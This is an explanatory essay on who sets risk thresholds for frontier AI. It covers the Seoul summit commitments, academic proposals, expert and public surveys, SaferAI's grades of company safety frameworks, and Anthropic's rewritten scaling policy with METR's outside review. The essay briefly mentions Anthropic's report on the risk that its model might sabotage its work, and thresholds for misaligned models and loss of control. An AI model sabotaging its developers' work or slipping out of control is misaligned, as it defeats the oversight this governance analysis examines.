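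Under clauses III and IV, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, and continue developing or deploying a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the firmest promise in the text, but the same company may set the threshold, estimate the risk and decide whether it has complied.

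Clauses V and VI commit companies to continually improving their methods, taking account of new standards, and assigning staff and resources to the work. Clause VII commits them to public transparency, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate. Under clause VIII, they commit to explaining "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

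The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. They could change their approach later if they gave public reasons.

### Input without a vote

Under the commitments, companies define the thresholds with outside input, but some coverage gave outsiders a larger role. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, described thresholds "developed in concert with" home governments, international agreements and external evaluators. Clause I names external evaluators as a source of test results, but clause II does not name them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* carried the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", but the French summit was the deadline for companies to publish, not a meeting to agree on limits. The law firm Freshfields was more accurate, writing that each company would state which risks are "deemed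 by it" to be intolerable.

The commitments do not define "trusted actor". Clause II names only home governments as an example, so each company can choose its other advisers. It might pick a demanding independent evaluator or a consultant who depends on it for work. The commitments give no specific role to the governments of other countries where a model could kill people, although a company may consult them.

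A company also does not have to follow the advice it receives. Suppose a home government tells a company that its threshold for biological weapons is ten times too high, and the company keeps it. The company has still obtained input. It must explain publicly how it decided, but the commitments do not require it to publish the government's advice or its reasons for rejecting it. Under Clause VIII, the company could disclose that the government took part but not that it disagreed. The phrase "if at all" also allows a company to report that nobody outside took part.

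Clause II also sets no timing for this input. A company could consult people while its thresholds were still open to change, or show them a finished draft the week before publication. The clause does not mention new input when a company revises its thresholds, which matters because all three early frameworks were designed to change.

Alignment with international agreements could have limited the companies' discretion, but governments at Seoul had only just agreed to start developing shared thresholds, so there were none to align with yet. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed the companies' promises but pointed out that they did not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the safeguards are sufficient. It explained that these things are hard to evaluate or to write into a commitment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the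 promises, and told the UK government that regulation would have to accompany them.

A home government might also give no view, because it lacks the expertise or does not want to be responsible for a number. The commitments set no deadline for a reply and do not specify what a company should do if none comes. A company could send its draft to a ministry, hear nothing and publish its thresholds unchanged, citing the words "as appropriate".

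## The dispute over legitimacy and expertise, 2024 to 2025

A month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, but urged companies to start defining them without waiting. The two recommendations are hard to combine because regulators have more legitimacy, while companies know more about the models.

### Why a company would set the limit too high

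The argument for letting regulators decide starts from externalities, the costs an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. A company that releases a model collects the revenue, but if somebody uses the model to make a weapon, most of the victims will not be the company's customers or shareholders. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators have better incentives than companies to choose a limit that suits society.

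They cite a study of Norwegian oil and gas, *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012). Norway's regulations required each operator to write its own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, on the principle that operators are fully responsible for finding and controlling their hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven examined this practice using expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They concluded that criteria written by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole, and argued that if a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should write them.

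An invented example shows how the interests diverge. A company expects $100 million in profit from releasing a model, and its customers gain another $400 million. The model could also cause a disaster costing $100 billion, of which the company would pay $1 billion before going bankrupt. On average, a release is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is lower than the gain divided by the loss:

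*for the company: $100 million ÷ $1 billion = 10%*

*for everyone together: $500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5%*

The company would gain from a limit 20 times looser than the one that is best for society, even if its staff estimated the risk honestly. Making it pay for all the damage would remove this difference in principle, but this company would run out of money after paying the first billion.

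The example assumes that a regulator would count everyone's gains and losses equally. It also measures both in dollars, which hides most of the difficulty.

### Three trade-offs that testing cannot settle

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone who sets a risk threshold has to make. The first is between harms and benefits. Maritime regulators tried to quantify it by calculating airlines' revenue per death, as a measure of aviation's benefit, and applying the same ratio to shipping. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. This method would suit AI less well, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

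In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are stricter about benefits than Koessler and colleagues. They call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Koessler and colleagues think whoever defines a threshold should always consider benefits, even if nobody may later use those benefits to excuse crossing it. They could therefore set a looser limit from the start for a technology that might cure major diseases. Raman and colleagues would weigh the possible cures only against risks that are not yet intolerable.

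The second trade-off concerns the money, time and effort that safeguards require. A regulator can set a looser limit where safeguards are burdensome. It can also combine a fixed ceiling with a duty to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable, as British nuclear regulators do. In AI, the developer will often know most about how burdensome a safeguard is, and has a reason to exaggerate the burden.

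Uncertainty creates the third trade-off. A strict limit will sometimes block a harmless model, and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety where the harm is severe and irreversible. They describe a Dutch nuclear rule that becomes much stricter as the possible death toll rises:

*highest acceptable probability per year of 10 × N deaths = 1 in 100,000 ÷ N²*

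The Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 people and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times stricter, whereas a rule that kept the average number of deaths constant would make it only ten times stricter. Extended to 10 million deaths, the Dutch formula would give a limit of 1 in 100 quadrillion, and nobody could check whether an AI model met it.

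Raman and colleagues would set capability thresholds well below the level that would be dangerous. For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert ability, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model after release. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and prefer to err on the side of safety where data are scarce.

An AI regulator that copied another industry's risk limit would still have to make these judgements. Existing limits on large accidents differ enormously between countries and activities, so the regulator would first have to decide which activity AI resembles.

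### Companies first, regulators later

Koessler and colleagues still want companies to start by setting their own limits. A company already accepts some risk with each release, and they expect a society to need a long time to agree on how much is acceptable. Until then, a company that writes down its limit at least gives others something to examine.

Under their plan, the company first chooses a risk threshold. It then maps how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, starting with a few important scenarios, and finds the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes a capability threshold, which the company uses for most decisions because capability is easier to measure than risk.

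The risk threshold still has a direct use. If an estimate exceeds it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It might also have to run further tests with outside evaluators.

However, the plan leaves the company free to depart from its own limit. It could find that a capability threshold lets through too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very useful or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. Either reason may be sound. But the same company would judge whether it is, and it would profit from the release. (One of the three authors discloses that a spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company.)

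Another danger was that the temporary arrangement would last. A year later, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that prominent AI companies had largely defined the risk thresholds. They thought models were starting to approach those thresholds, and that people would have to learn to refuse some releases.

### Civic legitimacy

European lawmakers had already faced a similar problem. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines draft rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education. Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable from these systems too, although they are not frontier models.

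The European Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking into account the state of the art. A company would still have to stop reducing risks at some point, even though the phrase sounds strict and seems to require no judgement about costs and benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the state of the art to determine that point. In practice, this would mean following the habits of large technology companies and the documents of technical standards bodies.

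Fraser and Bello y Villarino had two reasons to distrust that outcome. After the Commission ruled out economic considerations for medical devices, some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. And in January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, so as not to fall behind OpenAI. They accept that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that it changed its position for commercial reasons, which are not necessarily connected to how much risk is good for the public.

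Their remedy is "civic legitimacy", meaning that the people who judge acceptable risk need public standing as well as ability. They want affected groups to contribute and politically accountable regulators to make or guide the judgements. They admit that weighing people's interests against each other is hard even for judges, who have constitutional authority to do it, and see no reason to expect engineers to do better. They prefer rules that openly weigh costs against risks, while giving more weight to safety, over an "as far as possible" standard.

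The final Act still leaves the matter open. The passage that Koessler and colleagues quote requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment.

### What companies know, and what they gain

A company's knowledge of its model helps it estimate the risk but gives it no special authority to choose the limit. Defenders of company thresholds can answer that a company that sets its limit in advance at least cannot easily loosen it to fit a later estimate. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, but they warn that the company then has more reason to produce a low estimate. Because the evidence is thin, the company can usually find plausible assumptions that support one.

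One safeguard is to divide the estimate among several people. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge the chances of success at five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the weapon. Suppose, as an invented example, that the honest figure for each stage is 40%, given success at the one before:

*0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1%*

If one person made all five estimates and lowered each to 30%, the combined estimate would fall to about 0.24%, less than a quarter of the honest figure, though no single estimate would look unreasonable. Five assessors working separately would get this result only if they all estimated low. That might still happen if the company chose all five, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require external and more diverse assessors.

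### What governments lack, and what they want

A government can claim to speak for the people at risk, who can vote it out of office. Critics reply that officials do not understand frontier models well enough. A government can set a limit on deaths without knowing how a model works and leave companies to find the cheapest way to meet it, but it needs far more expertise to check compliance. Raman and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to submit a safety case, and building up government bodies able to assess it.

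They would also have researchers and civil society study how severe society-wide harms are, regulators set the acceptable levels of severity, and developers keep their models within those levels. Developers would remain responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events.

More technical staff would not remove a government's own reasons to want a loose limit. It may want a powerful model for its armed forces, fear that another country will build one first, or hope for economic growth. According to Noetel (2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*), Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" and feared that badly designed rules would slow innovation. This concern is legitimate, but an agency responsible for productivity will probably give it more weight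 than the victims of an accident would.

A government could keep its AI safety regulator separate from the ministries that buy or promote AI. British law similarly protected individual nuclear licensing decisions from interference. The separation would matter most when a government had a strong interest in a particular model, as the United States did when it intervened in releases in 2026.

Government rules can also change after an election. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Companies that had planned around the order could fairly complain of instability, but voters can only hold a government to account if the next one can reverse its decisions.

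### Risk without consent, at home and abroad

Unlike an airline passenger, who chooses to fly, a person who dies from an engineered virus has not agreed to the release of the model that helped design it. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of those affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable. They observe that risk thresholds draw mainly on utility, which adds up harms and benefits across everybody, and so may neglect fairness and individual rights.

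A strict rule of individual consent would forbid almost everything. Each driver imposes a small risk on every pedestrian, so a single pedestrian who objected could keep all cars off the road. Societies usually rely on collective consent instead. People accept some risks they did not choose because they had a say in the rules, get some of the benefits and have some protection against bearing far more than their share of the danger. A regulator can write this protection into a risk threshold. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on the risk to vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

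Collective consent works poorly across borders. The US nuclear regulator considers individual risk within 1 mile of a power station and risk to the population within 50 miles, and nearly everyone in those areas can vote in American elections. Koessler and colleagues note that AI companies offer their services globally and that harm could occur anywhere. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if a disaster caused by an American model struck people everywhere equally, about 96% of the victims would live abroad.

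A home government might protect foreigners anyway, since a limit strict enough for its own citizens would often protect them too, but this depends on where the harm would fall. Raman and colleagues point out that a rich country could withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poorer one. A model that is unlikely to breach well-defended American power grids might still help an attacker shut down a weaker grid elsewhere. An American regulator who looked only at American losses would find that risk tolerable.

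Foreign governments have some power, because they can bar a company from selling its model in their countries. The threat is stronger from a country with a large market. But a ban gives no protection against a virus that someone in another country designs with the model's help, and little against a model that anyone can download. For these risks, people abroad depend on an international agreement or on the goodwill of the company's home government.

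### Outside bodies and the people at risk

A trusted third party could have neither the company's profit motive nor the government's military interests. But an evaluator may need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and an auditor may need the company as a client. Either could lose work by being too strict. A law that guaranteed access, or a public body that chose the auditor, would reduce this dependence.

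Standards bodies have a similar problem. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe them as made up mostly of technology industry insiders, with little experience of human rights and little room for civil society. The European Commission asked the standards organisations to involve civil society groups, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that this would be enough. They cited research by Christine Galvagna (2023), which found that such groups often lack the money to take part, do not qualify for membership, or have little influence once they have joined.

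The usual objection to involving the public is that most people know too little about AI. This is a good reason not to ask them whether a model can design a virus, but a weaker reason not to ask how much risk of an epidemic they would accept in return for faster medical research.

Some useful knowledge is also not technical. Raman and colleagues include large-scale discrimination and misinformation among the harms that could become intolerable. They warn that a system that performs worse for groups with a history of mistreatment may cause deep resentment. People in those groups may understand this risk better than the developer's biosecurity staff, so Raman and colleagues want vulnerable groups to help identify the risks.

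### What experts preferred in 2024

The largest test of expert opinion on these arguments came from a team at GovAI, Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and 126 to 128 people answered those on who should set thresholds.

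| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | -0.03 |
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should decide had the lowest agreement of all 98 statements. Respondents also disliked leaving the decision to companies for the time being. Koessler and colleagues proposed a similar sequence, with companies deciding first, but they also wanted regulators to begin exploring thresholds.

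The score of -0.03 covers arrangements in which governments set outer bounds and companies choose their thresholds within them. An average this close to zero might mean that most people had no strong view, or that supporters and opponents cancelled each other out.

Mixed panels were clearly the favourite, but they were also the easiest option to support, because the statement included nearly every group and did not specify how the panel would decide. A panel in which companies hold a veto differs greatly from one in which they can only advise. If the members disagree about how many deaths are tolerable, someone must break the tie or leave things as they are.

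When asked whose input to seek, respondents gave academic and research institutions a score of 1.43, civil society 1.28, intergovernmental organisations 1.19, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. These scores partly reflect who answered, because many respondents were rating their own kind of institution. About 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. Some respondents cautioned that the public and affected people may lack the technical knowledge to contribute usefully.

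Respondents agreed more about checking thresholds than about setting them. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest in the survey, at 1.56, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, at 1.54. Respondents preferred that accredited third parties do the checking (1.28) rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). When the statement also allowed auditors without accreditation, agreement fell to 0.46.

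Respondents were neutral (0.00) on a rule that would block the release of any system that exceeded a risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues attributed this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. Respondents were also nearly neutral (-0.02) on Chauncey Starr's idea of deriving acceptable risk from the risks people take in everyday life. Expert opinion, comparisons with other industries and cost-benefit analysis each scored about 0.6.

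Schuett and colleagues also found several gaps between people in the private sector and everyone else:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |
| The computing power used in training should help identify models that need more scrutiny | -0.17 | 0.79 |
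| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.42 | 0.52 |

None of the reported gaps concerns who should set thresholds. But private-sector respondents were less keen on telling an independent public body about a breach, and on average they slightly disagreed with deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. That derivation is central to Koessler and colleagues' plan, which relies on companies to do it. The private-sector averages are all exact twelfths, which suggests that they come from only 12 people or a small multiple of 12, so the gaps are very uncertain.

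The survey does not represent AI experts in general. Only 116 people completed it, and about 61% of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Jonas Schuett and colleagues warn that they did not explicitly ask whether thresholds are appropriate, so the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey is also not fully independent of the argument it tests, because Schuett, its lead author, had also written *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* with Koessler and Anderljung.

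Raman and colleagues cite another survey, by Uuk and colleagues (2024), in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

The OECD also ran a public consultation on its AI website from July to October 2024, and 45 people took part. Twelve of them stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. When asked for useful reading, 11 recommended the paper by Koessler and colleagues, more than any other work. People who already read research on risk thresholds are hardly representative of the public, though they can offer informed comments.

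### How much risk the public would accept

Most polls about AI ask whether people are worried, not how much risk they would tolerate. In early 2024, for instance, Noetel, Saeri and Graham found that 80% of Australians wanted the prevention of catastrophic AI risks to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Two people could agree with this and still disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable. To measure tolerance, a survey has to specify a risk and what people would get in return for bearing it.

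A later survey of 933 Australians did so. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates its technical report to November 2025, and Noetel, a psychologist at the university, summarises the main results:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.
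- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support delays of 50 years.

These answers suggest that respondents would tolerate much less risk than many experts think AI already poses. Noetel quotes forecasters with good records who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

The survey results do not establish what limit a regulator should set, because the regulator must also decide how many people have to agree, which is another value judgement. If half of the respondents reject a 1% risk, a regulator who followed the majority might set the limit near 1%, while one who wanted nine people in ten to agree would have to set it much lower. Support for the ten-year delay also does not mean that people would accept the remaining 0.5% risk, since they may only prefer it to 5%.

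The comparison with aviation is also inexact, because it depends on how much flying is treated as equivalent to living with AI. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and says that experts rate the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher. A 2% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.027% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the yearly risk of death from AI would be about 8,000 times the risk of one flight, or about 800 times the yearly risk for someone who takes ten flights a year. Either way, AI would fall far short of the safety standard that respondents expected.

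Respondents had little trust in the likely decision-makers. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. When they had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. The Australian government also has limited power over the matter, since none of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments is based there.

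## What companies did about outside input, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2025, twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks. None of the frameworks explained how the company had decided how much risk to accept. Several gave outsiders a role in testing safeguards or auditing security, but almost none mentioned outsiders in connection with setting a risk limit.

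### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The fullest evidence comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which three of the six had helped write. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

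One criterion, close to the Seoul promise of input from trusted actors, covers whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators on its risk tolerance. For full marks, a framework had to describe a structured way of gathering public input and state when the company must get input from a regulator. Google DeepMind scored 10%, the mark for a bare acknowledgement, because it cited "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" as influences on its thresholds. The other eleven companies scored 0%. All twelve also scored 0% on a related criterion, which gave credit for justifying any risk tolerance looser than those of other industries.

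These two criteria barely affect the ranking. The one on consultation makes up about 0.9% of the total score (half of a fifth of 35% of a quarter). A company could score 99% without consulting anyone outside, so Anthropic's first place does not mean that it consulted more than the rest. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 54% overall by copying the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. On consultation, that company would score only 10%, the highest score any of the twelve received.

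The study covers only published frameworks, so a company that had discussed its thresholds with its home government in private would score 0% if its framework did not mention the discussions. That company would have kept its Seoul promise to consult, but if it never disclosed the discussions, it would have broken another promise made there, to explain how, if at all, governments and the public take part.

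The grades also measure commitments rather than conduct. SaferAI notes that xAI committed to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits. Grading involves judgement too, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had no framework to grade.

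Companies' rankings depend on what graders measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index whose 33 indicators in six areas cover much more than the frameworks. The institute rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its own narrow focus on written commitments. Meta promises more on modelling threats and on monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind more often leaves itself discretion.

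### Severe harm, at no stated probability

By SaferAI's grades, the companies that came closest to stating a risk tolerance defined severe harm but did not specify what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's definition, which covers misuse, starts at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages".

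Two companies with very different attitudes to risk could therefore both use OpenAI's wording, and readers couldn't tell from it which one accepted more risk. Suppose one would accept a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disaster that kills 2,000 people, and the other a 1 in a million chance. The first is accepting 20 expected deaths a year and the second 0.002.

The frameworks contain even less about harm that a model causes by acting on its own. According to SaferAI, xAI does not state how much risk of loss of control it would tolerate. Google DeepMind sets no criteria for acceptable risk alongside its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), because it says these thresholds are exploratory.

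### Outsiders as testers

The frameworks of five large developers clearly show the difference between choosing a limit and checking it. The table describes the 2025 versions that SaferAI graded.

| Company | Stated outside role in setting thresholds | Stated outside role in testing, checking or advice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Independent security audits for models at its "High" level; outside stress tests of safeguards |
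| Google DeepMind | No named body; uses research and information from industry forums | May involve outside experts; would share some information with "appropriate government authorities" |
| Meta | None | Consults outside experts on risk management "where relevant" |
| Microsoft | None | Mentions the value of learning from external review, without committing to an outside audit |
| xAI | None | May give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications |

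Even outside testing is mostly optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and executives usually make the final decision. In OpenAI's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on governments only for its categories of risk.

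A company can also share a lot with a government without asking its opinion. G42 committed to annual external audits and to giving its home government, the United Arab Emirates, more detail than the company publishes. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic's basic ones. In both cases the government learns of a decision the company has already made.

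Companies also revised their frameworks without describing any outside advice on the changes. In February 2025, xAI committed to external testing of its safeguards. By August it had reduced this to the optional sharing shown in the table. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as double the 2020 to 2024 pace. In the next version, it compared the pace with unspecified "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI accepts that such changes may reflect learning, but it found no published reasons that would let an outsider distinguish learning from backsliding.

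### When a rival goes first

Several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor behaves worse. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to do this only in an extreme emergency. According to GovAI, the second version of Anthropic's policy broadened the clause to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

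OpenAI has a similar provision, and in 2025 Google DeepMind added one that lets it justify releasing a model because the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta applies its threshold only to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The first developer to release a model with such a capability would cross that threshold, but the second might not, because the capability would no longer be unique.

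These clauses have a reasonable basis. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Withholding a model may also prevent very little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

An invented example shows how risk can keep rising under such a rule. Companies A, B and C each allow a new model to add no more than 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the models already on sale. Company A weakens its safeguards a little and releases a model that adds 0.02 points. Company B loosens its own safeguards to match, and its slightly better model adds another 0.02. Company C does the same, and the process repeats with the next generation of models.

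*total added risk = number of rounds × 3 companies × 0.02 percentage points*

The total is 0.06 points after one round and 0.12 after two. If society had set a limit of 0.1 points, the companies would pass it in the second round, and they would pass a limit of 1 point in the seventeenth. A higher limit would take longer to reach, but the companies would still pass it without any of them breaking its rule or miscalculating.

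One company also can't easily undo the damage alone. Suppose A restores its safeguards after the second round. Most of the attackers it turns away go to B or C, so the total falls by only 0.01 points, to 0.11. The same would happen if only B or only C restored its safeguards. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model is responsible for 0.01 points. Those figures add up to 0.03, and no company reports the remaining 0.09 points.

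Someone would have to limit the total risk, and no single company can. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in 2026, but used it to explain why it would promise less on its own.

### Anthropic's case for promising less alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Many people read this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contained this commitment.

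Anthropic gave its reasons in the new policy and kept them through the four revisions up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

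A second reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave companies an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because they might then have to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. As promised, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

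If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic may well have been right that the old threshold was a poor one, but it made this change itself, and it had found it difficult to show that its model was below the old threshold.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

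The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users and security controls. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Under it, each developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Making that argument would probably require security good enough to stop some governments from stealing the model.

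Anthropic cannot commit to following these recommendations "unilaterally", it writes, but it makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard, and delay if it must.
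- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the same situation Anthropic uses to justify the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a delay but does not promise one.

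Anthropic writes that third parties, rather than companies, would ideally determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. If countries do this through national laws, it wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence and avoid a race to the bottom. Until then, auditors or standards bodies might make these decisions under voluntary arrangements.

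This would give third parties more than a checking role. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer must show that its model would not make people "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. A body that accepts or rejects the developer's case has to decide how large an increase is significant, and therefore how much risk the public should bear.

### Risk reports and the rules for outside review

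The main addition in version 3 is a public risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic describes the threats, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover unreleased models if misalignment or automated research makes them significantly riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the risk looks small next to that of competitors' models.

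Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major part in the decision. In either case, Anthropic estimates the remaining risk and then weighs it against the benefits, whereas in international standards the criteria for acceptable risk come first.

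Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable" and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not properly judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. In Anthropic's illustration, the computing power and efficiency behind a model normally improve ninefold in a year. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one:

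*9 × 9 = an 81-fold improvement in a year*

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors leave the overall pace unchanged. It explained that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. But the threshold also determines when Anthropic must accept an outside review, and Anthropic both defined it and judges whether it has been met.

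Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. They must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise the reasoning, the risk estimate and the redactions, but cannot block a release. Their comments may arrive after the company has made its decision, though Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. It calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

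A separate yearly review by a third party covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. It does not cover whether the results were safe.

### METR looks inside

In the autumn of 2026, METR carried out a substantial outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), using a private version of the report and other internal data. The automated research threshold did not require Anthropic to invite a reviewer, because the company had not yet concluded that it had reached that threshold.

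In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it at that time. The two findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to give notice before the danger is high.

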